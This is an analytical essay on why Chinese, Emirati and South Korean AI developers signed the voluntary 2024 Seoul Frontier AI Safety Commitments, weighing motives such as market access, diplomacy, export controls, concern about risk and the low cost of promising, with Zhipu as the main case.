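# Why AI developers outside the West adopt Western-style safety commitments

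## What the commitments ask and which non-Western companies signed

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a voluntary pledge by developers of advanced artificial intelligence to test their models for severe risks and hold back any model they cannot make safe enough. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the pledge, also called the Seoul commitments, on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies agreed to it that day, and four more had joined by February 2025. Seven of the twenty are non-Western developers, meaning developers of general-purpose AI models with headquarters outside Europe, North America and Australasia. The label is purely geographic, so it covers South Korean companies, whose government is a close ally of the United States, as well as Chinese ones.

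Companies seldom explain why they sign such commitments, so the motives of those seven must mostly be inferred. Possible explanations include access to foreign markets, real worry about the technology, and the ease of making a promise nobody can enforce. Judging between them requires being precise about what the companies promised.

### The text of the pledge

The plain-text copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs. The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones.

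The core of the pledge commits companies first to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They then set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and explain how they chose them. They say which safeguards will keep a model below the thresholds, such as changes to its behaviour or tighter security around its weights (the trained parameters, which would let a thief run the model). Finally, they set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. They may continue only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, and in the extreme case they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

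In the other paragraphs, signatories promise to keep improving their methods, assign staff and money to the work, tell the public how they are carrying it out, and explain what part outsiders play in checking them. The preamble also lists good practices, including red-teaming (paying people to attack a model to find its faults), protection against insider theft, and tools that let users recognise AI-generated audio and video.

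The one commitment with a deadline was for each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit in the series. This document would set out in specific terms how the commitments applied to the company's own models. The next summit was the AI Action Summit in Paris. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, a paper on such frameworks written shortly beforehand, gives the summit's dates as 10–11 February 2025.

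The wording gives companies considerable discretion. They set their own thresholds and judge whether a model has crossed one. They may withhold information from the public if disclosing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They may also change their approach later if they announce the change publicly and give reasons. Because the pledge covers only frontier models, a developer some distance behind the leaders can argue that most of it does not yet apply to its models.

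The text of the commitments contains no penalty, no inspector and no deadline after Paris, so nothing enforces them. For *AI Seoul Summit*, Computer Weekly asked the UK's technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments. A spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and gave no date. British officials already had some reason to doubt that developers would comply. Four developers had agreed at the previous summit to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, but three had yet to provide access, according to an April 2024 Politico report cited in the same article.

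The British government that took office in July 2024 planned legislation that would build on the voluntary commitments and place binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful systems, according to the UK government's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*. In July 2025 ministers were still relying on persuasion. When a member of Parliament asked that month how the government would ensure that signatories honoured their promises, the minister Feryal Clark answered that it expected them "to stand by their agreements" and was in discussion with all major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

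### What goes into a safety framework

A framework turns the pledge into "if-then" statements: if a model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by late 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sorts their contents into nine elements:

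- capability thresholds, the specific abilities that would call for new protections
- security for model weights
- safeguards on deployment, such as limits on who can use the model
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities, so that the developer does not underestimate it
- a timetable for testing
- internal and external oversight
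- a procedure for revising the framework

For example, G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, sets its biological-weapons threshold at a model that enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. A developer with a threshold like this tests its models for that ability at set times. If a model comes close to the threshold, the developer tightens security around the weights and restricts what the released model will do. If those measures fall short, the developer does not release the model, and stricter frameworks also require it to stop development.

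Only two of the twelve frameworks come from non-Western developers. METR finds all nine elements in G42's framework, as it does in those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It finds five in the framework of Naver, the South Korean internet company. Naver's has conditions for halting deployment but, on METR's reading, no capability thresholds, which are central to the Seoul text. METR's count covers only whether an element is present, and a company can include one and still handle it badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), such frameworks share a weakness because developers lack clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable and for linking a model's measured abilities to that level.

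### The seven non-Western signatories

The UK government's press release of 21 May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the first sixteen companies to sign. Five are non-Western: Zhipu, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver and Samsung Electronics. The pledge's landing page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that officials added more organisations on 7 February 2025. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified them the same day as the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI, which joined Zhipu, previously the only Chinese signatory.

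| Developer | Home | What it does | On the list since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | China | Large language models; investors include Alibaba companies, Tencent and Xiaomi | May 2024 |
| MiniMax | China | Models for text, images and other media, and character chatbots; Alibaba and Tencent are investors | February 2025 |
| 01.AI | China | Open-source language models; Kai-Fu Lee, formerly of Google and Microsoft, founded it | February 2025 |
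| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Technology group with AI and cloud businesses | May 2024 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Research institute that releases open-source language models | May 2024 |
| Naver | South Korea | Internet company with its own language models | May 2024 |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Electronics and chip maker with AI on its devices | May 2024 |

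The February date is a little odd because MiniMax and 01.AI appeared on the list just three days before the Paris summit opened, when their frameworks were due. That was the only deadline in the commitments. The two companies may have agreed earlier than the page shows.

A company's signature is also weak evidence that its government signed. Governments had two texts of their own to sign in Seoul, and the law firm Freshfields lists the signatories in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). South Korea joined both the Seoul Declaration, a statement of principles by ten countries and the European Union, and a more widely signed ministerial statement on developing shared risk thresholds. The United Arab Emirates joined only the ministerial statement. China joined neither, although Zhipu, a Chinese company, signed the company commitments. *From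 Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, points out that China had signed the declaration at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England, and went on to sign the one in Paris. Its missing signature in Seoul is therefore not evidence of a general Chinese boycott.

Two other pledges are easy to confuse with this one. Naver and Samsung were also among fourteen companies that agreed to a Seoul AI Business Pledge on the summit's second day. TRT World's *Top AI firms pledge 'responsible' tech development* describes it as a broader promise to minimise risks and help socially vulnerable people. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge through a Chinese industry body.

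### How Western the template is

The origins of the Seoul commitments are fairly clear. METR proposed the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published the first one that September. In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, issued ahead of the Bletchley summit of November 2023, the UK government advised developers to set risk thresholds in advance, attach specific safeguards to each, and be prepared to pause if the safeguards were missing. These steps make up most of the sequence in the Seoul commitments, which came half a year later. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then adopted their own frameworks, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* traces the Seoul commitments to the three companies' documents.

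"Western-style" is a reasonable description of where the template came from, but a less accurate one of who owns it. South Korea issued the commitments jointly with Britain, and its science minister, Lee Jong-ho, presented them as the work of global companies in collaboration with both governments. The press release also names among the precedents the Hiroshima code of conduct, which came out of a G7 process chaired by Japan. The text leaves room for national authority. Companies are to define their thresholds with input from "home governments as appropriate" (China's, in Zhipu's case) and to share with them, again as appropriate, details they keep from the public.

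China also has AI safety rules of its own, so "Western-style" should not suggest that safety rules as such are a Western import. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes Chinese regulations of August 2023 that require providers of many public-facing generative AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. These duties are binding, unlike the Seoul commitments, but they mainly concern content and ordinary security. Under the Seoul template, companies also try to say in advance which catastrophic abilities would be too dangerous, and promise to stop at that point.

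The template has also changed since 2024. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy up to version 3.4, and Zhang and colleagues report that the February 2026 revision dropped the company's commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of nine developers, concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. A non-Western company that copied the 2024 template faithfully could now have a stricter written commitment to pause than the laboratory that wrote the original.

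### Signing, publishing and following

Much commentary on these pledges runs together three different acts, each of which costs a company more than the one before.

Companies give up almost nothing by signing. Their names appear on a government list beside Google and OpenAI, and their executives are quoted in the press release. In May 2024, those quoted included the heads of Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute and the chief technology officer of G42. All three praised safety, but none mentioned a specific threshold or a model to which it would apply.

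Publishing a framework takes work because a company has to define which risks it considers intolerable, and outsiders can then hold it to that definition. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated index, lists Naver and G42 among the companies that have published frameworks, and Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute among those that have not. Samsung falls between the two groups because its framework covers AI that runs on its devices. It is doubtful that this satisfies a promise about severe risks from frontier models, though a company that builds mainly small models may reasonably have had little else to write.

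Following the framework is the expensive part, at least when a model may have reached a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic could not clearly rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached one, so it launched the model with the stronger protections its policy required at that level, including better security for the weights. This took money and effort, but Anthropic could still sell the model. A halt would have cost far more, and Anthropic later withdrew its promise to halt. Zhang and colleagues cite the governance researcher Jonas Schuett's argument that pausing development is so costly that companies have strong incentives to comply only superficially.

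Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of compliance they are looking at. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve published frameworks, found the commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54 per cent on the study's scale, three times the median. A developer can also do some of the work without publishing anything. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek, a Chinese company that never signed the Seoul commitments, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and for skill at cyberattacks but did not disclose the evaluations.

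For a similar reason, a clean record is weak evidence. The halt clause applies only when a model reaches a threshold and the available safeguards fail, so a developer whose models never get that far can comply for years without giving anything up.

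## Five explanations for signing and what each predicts

Companies with quite different motives could all sign safety commitments and have clean records. One way to tell the motives apart is to work out what a company with each motive would do, then look for conduct that only some of the motives would produce.

Five explanations cover most of the plausible reasons: access to foreign markets, a government's diplomacy, conditions attached to American technology, real concern about risk, and the small burden a promise imposes. More than one can apply to the same company, since its sales staff may want the pledge for one reason and its safety researchers for another.

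### What a company gets from signing

A developer that sells abroad has to reassure customers, investors and regulators who cannot inspect its models themselves. A place on a government's list of responsible companies is an easy substitute for inspection. Jennifer Nash, writing in a National Academies volume, observes that American trade associations imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public and government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. Chinese AI developers plausibly have a similar problem abroad, because a buyer who distrusts one Chinese model may well distrust the others too.

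If foreign legitimacy is the motive, the signatories should be the companies with the most foreign business to win, and they should sign shortly before they enter a foreign market or raise money there. They should follow the clauses that outsiders can check, particularly those on publication, and stay vague about halting. Once they have foreign customers, they should keep up the effort only as long as those customers keep checking. If a foreign government shuts a company out of its market, the company has little reason to keep complying.

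The diplomatic explanation is that the government wants the signature more than the company does. A government that is hosting a summit, or wants more say over international rules, looks more serious if its own companies have made safety promises. The companies agree because they depend on that government for permits, contracts and funding. If so, national champions and state-backed institutes should sign, often several at once, around summits and state visits. Their wording should stay close to official language and avoid giving foreign inspectors any power. Their effort to keep the promises should rise and fall with the government's interest. Zhipu's signature fits poorly with the simplest version of this explanation, since China joined neither of the texts for governments in Seoul. Still, a government that prefers not to sign may find it useful to have one of its companies take part.

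Export controls, which require a licence to send listed technology such as advanced AI chips to certain buyers, create a much more specific reward. An American official deciding on a licence worries that the chips, or the weights of models trained on them, will end up with someone else. A company that has promised to secure its weights and screen its users gives that official something to cite in approving the licence. The official, or an American business partner, can also write such promises into the deal. This explanation makes an unusually sharp prediction about who signs. A company that expects a refusal whatever it promises gains nothing by promising, so the explanation should apply to Gulf companies more than to Chinese ones. The resulting frameworks should be detailed about security but can include little about halting development, which doesn't stop chips from being resold. After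 approval, a company has a continuing reason to comply if the American government can revoke the licence, but not if the licence covered a single shipment.

Some developers may sign because they are worried about what their models could do. They could test their models without a pledge, but signing might encourage rivals to take the same precautions, and it gives safety staff something to point to when colleagues want to release a model early. If this explanation is right, such a company should start testing before anyone asks, sign whether or not customers care, and keep the most demanding clauses, above all the risk thresholds and the conditions for halting. It should also keep honoring the commitments after the publicity fades.

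However, even a sincerely worried developer may carry on if its competitors do, believing that stopping alone would achieve nothing. Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment does not prove that the commitment was insincere, and non-Western developers should be judged by the same standard.

On the low-cost explanation, a company needs no particular reward to sign when an organiser asks, because the promise costs it nothing and refusing looks bad. Nearly every invited company should accept, including those without a frontier model. They should favour qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and do nothing that takes staff or money. A new reward would not change their behaviour, but more expensive compliance would. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a similar forecast about American laboratories, warning that their voluntary information-sharing with the federal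 government would probably prove insufficient as transparency becomes more expensive (CNAS 2025). Although this is a forecast rather than a finding, low-cost promises are clearly not unique to non-Western companies.

Low cost also differs from the other four explanations because it concerns what a company gives up by signing, while they concern what it gains. This makes it easy to combine with any of them. If a company gives up almost nothing by signing, a one-in-fifty chance of impressing a customer is reason enough to do it. Low cost is therefore probably part of the explanation in every case, and it is harder to tell whether anything else is.

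| Explanation | Who signs | When | Clauses kept or dropped | Once the reward arrives or disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy and market access | Exporters and companies seeking foreign investors | Before a foreign launch or share sale | Keeps publication and transparency; vague about halting | Continues while customers check; stops if the market closes |
| Government diplomacy | National champions and state-backed institutes, often together | Around summits and state visits | Keeps official language; drops foreign inspection | Rises and falls with the government's interest |
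| Export-control and partnership conditions | Companies with a realistic chance of a licence or an American partner | Before a licensing or investment decision | Keeps weight security and user screening; can omit halting development | Continues if the partner can withdraw; fades after a one-off approval or if controls end |
| Real concern about risk | Companies already working on severe risks | At any time, often after testing has begun | Keeps thresholds and halting, perhaps on condition that rivals do too | Continues without a reward |
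| Low cost of promising | Almost every company with an invitation | When an organiser asks | Keeps qualifiers; drops whatever needs staff or money | Does little from the start; defaults when compliance becomes expensive |

### Where the predictions overlap

Signing in May 2024 fits all five explanations, because the Seoul summit offered publicity abroad, a diplomatic occasion at home and a direct request from the organisers. Publishing a framework is somewhat better evidence, but it rules out only the strongest version of the low-cost explanation.

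Legitimacy and real concern are the hardest explanations to tell apart, since both can lead a company to publish a careful framework in English. It would help to know whether the company has done anything for safety that hurts it with customers, such as publishing a test in which its own model did dangerously well, or withholding a feature that buyers wanted. It would also help to know whether its safeguards differ by market. A company that wants to reassure foreigners has reason to protect the version it sells abroad, but one that fears a biological attack should protect the domestic version just as carefully, because the harm does not depend on where the user lives.

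A developer's decisions about releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run or alter, are another clue to why it signed. Users can remove many of the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model. A company concerned about severe misuse should therefore be more reluctant to release weights as its models approach a threshold, while a company seeking foreign adoption may want to release them as widely as possible. These decisions are weak evidence of motive at best, because some developers sincerely believe that openness makes AI safer.

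In the Gulf, diplomacy and export controls are hard to distinguish as explanations because governments negotiate over chips directly. A state visit and an export licence may come in the same week. Companies in the same country that do not need American chips would be a useful comparison. If they also sign, diplomacy is the more likely reason. If only the chip buyers sign, and their frameworks are most specific about securing model weights, the licence probably mattered more.

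Diplomacy can also look like a search for foreign legitimacy, but the document's intended audience helps somewhat to tell them apart. A company that wants foreign customers will translate its promises and publish them where those customers will see them. If a promise exists only in the home language, and a domestic body close to the government keeps the list of signatories, it is probably meant for home officials.

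The most informative event would be the loss of a reward. If a company that had signed lost its access to American technology or to a large foreign market but kept publishing safety tests, concern about risk would explain that much better than the export-control explanation would. Even so, the company might be hoping to regain access, or its own government might still be watching, so it would take several years of such conduct to support a strong conclusion.

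### Staff shortages and domestic law

A company can also break a promise it meant to keep. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes specialists and money, and few people outside the leading laboratories have done it. A smaller developer may sign in good faith and then find it has nobody who can write the framework. From outside, this looks the same as indifference, because in both cases the company misses the deadline and publishes no framework.

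A company that lacks the staff to keep its promise should differ from one that doesn't intend to keep it in how it handles the parts that take little work. A company short of staff can still explain publicly why it is late, run tests that others have already published, and accept outside help. Its efforts should also grow as it does. If it raises a large sum, hires hundreds of engineers and still publishes nothing two years later, a lack of staff becomes a less plausible explanation. A polished framework doesn't prove sincerity either, because a rich company can pay for one without changing how it trains its models.

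A developer may also sign with its own legislature in mind, which a foreign observer could mistake for a wish to impress foreigners. It might hope that a voluntary promise will make a law look unnecessary, or it might expect the law to pass and want practice in complying and some influence over the details. In either case it should sign while legislation is pending and favour clauses that resemble the bill. Afterwards, a company that was trying to prevent the law has no further use for its pledge, while one that was preparing for it will fold the promises into its legal compliance.

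Domestic rules mattered to Chinese companies that adopted ISO 14001, an earlier international standard for environmental management. For *Influence of Motivations for Seeking ISO 14001 Certification on Perceptions of EMS*, Fryxell, Lo and Chung surveyed 128 facilities in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou about why they had sought certification. The facilities ranked regulatory compliance first, reputation second and environmental performance third. Respondents in such surveys tend to flatter themselves, so one would expect environmental performance to rank higher. The result applies only partly to AI. An environmental management system helps a factory obey existing pollution laws, but a framework about catastrophic misuse would do less to satisfy a Chinese regulator, whose binding rules mostly concern other things.

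### Why the cost of a signal matters

Political scientists have long studied how governments convince one another that they mean what they say. Their usual answer is a costly signal, an action that reveals intention because a party without that intention would find it too burdensome. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applied the idea to AI. The brief, published by CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that the sender cannot back down from without political, reputational or financial loss.

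The brief distinguishes four mechanisms, a division that comes from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper by Kai Quek:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that will be embarrassing to break. CSET's examples include public commitments to test AI models, so the Seoul commitments belong here.
- Sunk costs fall due at the start whatever happens later, as when a company builds facilities for testing its models.
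- Installment costs fall due over time. Letting outsiders verify a system year after year is an example.
- Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can recover some of them through what it does later. CSET puts investment in more interpretable models in this group.

Signing a pledge constrains a company only if someone will punish it for breaking the pledge. The Seoul text has no penalties, so the punishment would have to come from customers, investors, journalists or officials. Hiring a testing team costs money even if nobody is paying attention, so it is better evidence of intent than a signature, though outsiders may not be able to tell whether the team has any influence.

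An invented example shows why it matters how much a pledge demands of its signatories. Suppose there are 100 sincere developers, which intend to keep their promises, and 100 insincere ones, which do not. An observer who knows nothing about a particular company would put its chance of being sincere at 50 per cent. Organisers then offer everyone a pledge that demands little, and 90 of the sincere companies and 80 of the insincere ones sign. Of the 170 signatories, 90 are sincere, so learning that a company has signed raises the observer's estimate only to 53 per cent.

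Now suppose the test is a costly act, such as holding back a finished model for several months while outsiders examine it. Fifty sincere companies and ten insincere ones do this. A company that has done it therefore has a 50/60, or 83 per cent, chance of being sincere.

The shift is easiest to see in odds, the number of sincere companies for each insincere one. The pledge multiplies the odds of sincerity by 90/80, or 1.125, and the costly act multiplies them by 50/10, or 5. An observer with a different starting probability would apply the same multipliers but reach a different final probability. A sceptic who began at 20 per cent would reach 22 per cent after the pledge and 56 per cent after the costly act.

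In the same invented example, ten sincere companies and twenty insincere ones turned down the easy pledge, so a refusal halves the odds that a company is sincere. When nearly everyone signs, refusing is more informative than signing. That holds only if every company was invited, and a missing name on the Seoul list may just mean that nobody asked. Half of the sincere companies also avoided the more demanding act, because it burdens sincere companies too, so failing to do it is far from proof of bad faith.

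A costly commitment is also weaker evidence of sincerity when the reward for it is bigger. Suppose a chip licence depends on the same delay, and 80 sincere companies and 70 insincere ones accept it. The multiplier drops from 5 to about 1.14, barely above that of the free pledge, although the delay costs just as much. Costly compliance by a company that needs American chips is therefore strong evidence against the low-cost explanation but rather weak evidence of real concern.

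In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply similar reasoning to governments, considering how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that a promise reassures rivals only if even an aggressive government would expect to lose more than it gained by breaking it. Otherwise, such a government could feign restraint until it had the advantage, then break its promise. They also doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking promises to foreign adversaries. Customers in China or the Emirates seem no more likely to leave a developer for breaking a promise it made at a summit in Seoul.

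Intentions can change as well, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Standard models of signalling assume that each party's aims stay fixed, but leaders leave office or change their minds. Companies probably change faster than governments do. A signature from May 2024 is evidence about the people running the company then, and a new chief executive or a stock-market listing could make it obsolete. So a company that breaks a promise in 2026 may still have been sincere in 2024.

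Outsiders can also misjudge how much a commitment burdens a company. CSET notes that companies may assess such burdens differently from governments, and from companies in other sectors or countries. A promise to consult the home government might worry an American developer but be no burden to a state-backed institute. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises three related problems: a signal can be easy to send without performing the action behind it, its meaning depends on context, and that meaning shifts over time. All three apply to the Seoul list. A company can easily sign without doing what it promised. Naver and Samsung were also invited by a summit that their own government was co-hosting, so declining would have been more awkward for them than for a Chinese company.

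### What other voluntary regimes suggest

AI safety pledges are too new and have too few signatories for statistical study. Older voluntary regimes offer better data on decoupling, which means formally adopting a policy without changing conduct.

#### The chemical industry

The closest parallel is probably Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association launched in October 1989. Over the previous decade, favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 per cent. The accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, had damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The association required its members to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. But companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and outside checks were not required. One board member described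 the approach as gentle and lacking enforcement.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined which companies joined the programme and whether joining made a difference. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and calculated whether each facility emitted more than expected for its size and line of business.

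Companies that were large, well known or concentrated on chemicals were more likely to join. They had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join. King and Lenox had expected this, because a poor performer that joins can say after an accident that it was following accepted practice. It can also hide among better companies if outsiders cannot tell them apart.

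After joining, members improved no faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in some of the statistical models, but the difference was not significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies, so King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that membership made anyone worse. They also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. Meanwhile, the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large improvement since joining even though the programme had no measurable benefit for its members.

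The industry responded to criticism by pointing to a modernised management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, the Duke Chronicle reported in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Lenox told the newspaper that the industry was getting cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

Much of this applies to AI developers, who also choose their own thresholds, judge their own compliance and share a reputation with their competitors. The study also gives a reason to expect some of the least careful developers to sign, which is the opposite of what we would expect if developers signed out of real concern. But the two cases differ in two significant ways. Chemical companies had to adopt Responsible Care to remain in a trade association that lobbied for them, while the Seoul signatories received no comparable set of services.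 AI also has no public register like the one for toxic emissions, so decoupling would be easier to hide and much harder to study.

American nuclear power is a more encouraging precedent. Joseph Rees studied the industry's self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and concluded that it had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox attribute the contrast to the institute having fewer members, less fierce competition among them, and the backing of a federal regulator. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of an operator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. If AI works the same way, developers should be most likely to keep a pledge where a domestic regulator can punish them for breaking it.

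#### Quality standards and social reports in China

Two studies of Chinese companies give more direct evidence on whether it matters who is watching. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor (2006) examined Chinese firms certified under ISO 9000, a family of international standards for quality management. All the firms had passed the same formal test, but they chose how fully to comply from day to day based on what their customers preferred, how closely those customers monitored them, and what punishment the firms expected for lapses.

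This supports the legitimacy explanation, including its prediction that effort will last only while buyers pay attention. But AI customers are in a weaker position than the customers in that study. A manufacturer can inspect the parts it buys and visit the factory, while a language model's customer can measure its quality but usually cannot tell whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities before training finished. The customer also has less reason to ask, since safeguards against a biological attack mostly protect other people. I therefore expect symbolic compliance to be more common for AI safety than for quality control.

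*Corporate Social Responsibility Reporting in China* (Marquis and Qian, 2014) looks instead at how firms respond to signals from their government, using the social responsibility reports of roughly 1,600 listed Chinese companies between 2006 and 2009. Firms' dependence on the state influenced whether they issued a report, while the risk that officials would monitor them influenced whether there was real activity behind it.

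That pattern fits the diplomatic explanation, if we add that a government can ask for a document without checking what happens afterwards. The pattern applies best to pledges that Chinese companies sign at home under official encouragement, and less well to the Seoul commitments, which two foreign governments requested. Officials also need different skills to verify a claim about a model's capacity for cyberattacks than one about charity or pollution, so even an attentive government may find the claim about the model hard to monitor.

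#### Human rights treaties

Governments, like AI developers, can sign commitments they do not intend to keep. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui analysed government repression from 1976 to 1999 and found that governments often ratified human rights treaties as window dressing, and that their practices sometimes got worse afterwards. But the treaties also helped make human rights a standard that campaigners could hold governments to, and pressure from international civil society was associated with better practices.

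Beth Simmons reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), which combines statistical analysis with case studies. She finds that treaties make the most difference where citizens have both a reason to invoke them and enough freedom to do so, especially in countries that are partly democratic or becoming so. She also distinguishes sincere ratifiers from strategic ones, which join because other governments are joining and expect any negative consequences to come later, if at all. Other governments share a treaty's aims but do not ratify it, for instance because of obstacles in their own legal systems.

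Strategic ratification closely matches the low-cost explanation. DeepSeek may be an AI counterpart to the sincere non-ratifier, given its reported testing. The way treaties eventually worked applies less easily to AI commitments. Citizens can sometimes use a ratified treaty in court, but they can only quote the Seoul commitments. Independent campaigners have little freedom to quote them against a national champion in China or the United Arab Emirates. They have considerably more in South Korea, so a signature should constrain a Korean developer somewhat more than a Chinese or Emirati one, even if all three signed for the same reason.

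## Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI: the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI all signed the Seoul commitments, and all three missed the only deadline in them. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, has answered two detailed surveys about its safety work, listed its shares in Hong Kong and, in August 2026, withheld a model's weights because of what the model could do. There is much less evidence about MiniMax and 01.AI, so any explanation of why Chinese developers signed has to rely mostly on Zhipu.

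### When they signed and what they said about it

When Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, its chief executive praised safety only in general terms. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the list of signatories in February 2025, days before the Paris summit. MLex's report on the additions included no comment from either company, and the UK technology ministry did not respond to MLex's questions.

MiniMax and 01.AI gave no reasons for signing, so the best available clue is the timing. Foreign interest in Chinese AI was unusually high that week. DeepSeek, which did not sign, was getting most of the attention. It had just released a free app that reportedly did not need the most powerful chips, and Nvidia's share price had plunged. MiniMax and 01.AI may therefore have signed to gain market access, by letting foreign customers see their names beside Google's and OpenAI's. But the organisers also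 had reason to want more Chinese names, since a list with three Chinese companies looks more like a global agreement than a list with one. They may have asked the two companies, who agreed because signing required little of them and they saw no reason to refuse. The timing fits both explanations equally well.

### Zhipu's place on the Entity List

In January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed, the US Commerce Department added the company to its Entity List of foreign organisations that face extra export controls. The department said it did so because Zhipu's AI research helped to modernise China's military. Zhipu denies American allegations of military ties, according to the Future of Life Institute.

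Signing therefore did not protect Zhipu. Given the stated ground, it is hard to see how it could have, because a promise to guard model weights against theft would not reassure an official who thinks the company itself is the problem.

We can't infer from the Commerce Department's listing of Zhipu what the company hoped for when it signed in May 2024. It may have believed, wrongly, that a good reputation in London and Seoul would help it in Washington. MiniMax and 01.AI are more informative cases, because they joined the list of signatories about three weeks after the Commerce Department acted, when any Chinese developer could see that the pledge had not protected Zhipu. The hope of relief from export controls is therefore a poor explanation for their signatures, unless they had agreed much earlier and the British government was slow to update its page.

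Zhipu's conduct after it lost access to American technology in January 2025 is a partial test of whether it signed the commitments only to keep that access. If it had, it should then have lost interest in them. Zhipu did fail to publish a safety framework the following month, but nothing suggests that it would have published one otherwise. Its safety work continued and became more visible over the next eighteen months. Zhipu might have been hoping to get off the US Entity List, but it would be strange to do the safety work for that reason and omit the one document it had promised foreign governments.

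### Two surveys and no framework

Zhang and colleagues found that eight signatories, including Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, have not published the safety framework they promised. The other five are not Chinese.

Zhipu's failure is the easiest to examine because the company has answered questions about it twice. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the American non-profit behind the AI Safety Index, sent developers similar questionnaires for the index's July 2025 and July 2026 editions, and several of Zhipu's answers changed between the two.

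| Question | Answer in 2025 | Answer in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of its safety framework | Published, with implementation in progress | None published yet |
| Technical safety staff | Confidential | Ten or more, working on immediate product safety |
| Tests on versions trained to excel at dangerous tasks | Three or more areas, among them biology, chemistry and cyberattacks | No more than two areas; it named deception and autonomy |
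| Emergency response | Can withdraw or restrict a model quickly; has a written plan and government contacts | The same, plus a full live drill in the past year |
| Telling the authorities about an unacceptable risk | Written policy to notify a regulator | The same |
| Plan for keeping human-level AI under control | Exists, but unpublished because its models are not at that level | Exists, but unpublished because the field is changing quickly |

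Zhipu's July and 2026 answers about the framework cannot both be right unless it withdrew a document in between. The Future of Life Institute (2025) looked for public frameworks that November and found none from Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba. In July, Zhipu may have counted an internal document, ticked the wrong box or exaggerated. Its 2026 answer was an admission against its own interest, made after outsiders had checked the earlier claim. This is a small example of scrutiny making a company more candid without making it do what it had promised.

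Asked about models that exceed the "unacceptable-risk" threshold in a developer's own safety framework, Zhipu says that it has to report them to a regulator. This policy is odd without a framework, because nobody outside the company knows which models would count. Zhipu may define the threshold internally, or it may leave the judgement to the regulator.

Reviewers for the 2026 index thought the safety ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek owed more to Chinese regulation than to the companies' own leadership, and one described deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". Zhipu received a D-minus overall and an F for risk assessment. It told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before releasing its latest flagship model. The reviewers found Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers, and it was the only one of the three Chinese companies in the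 index to return the survey.
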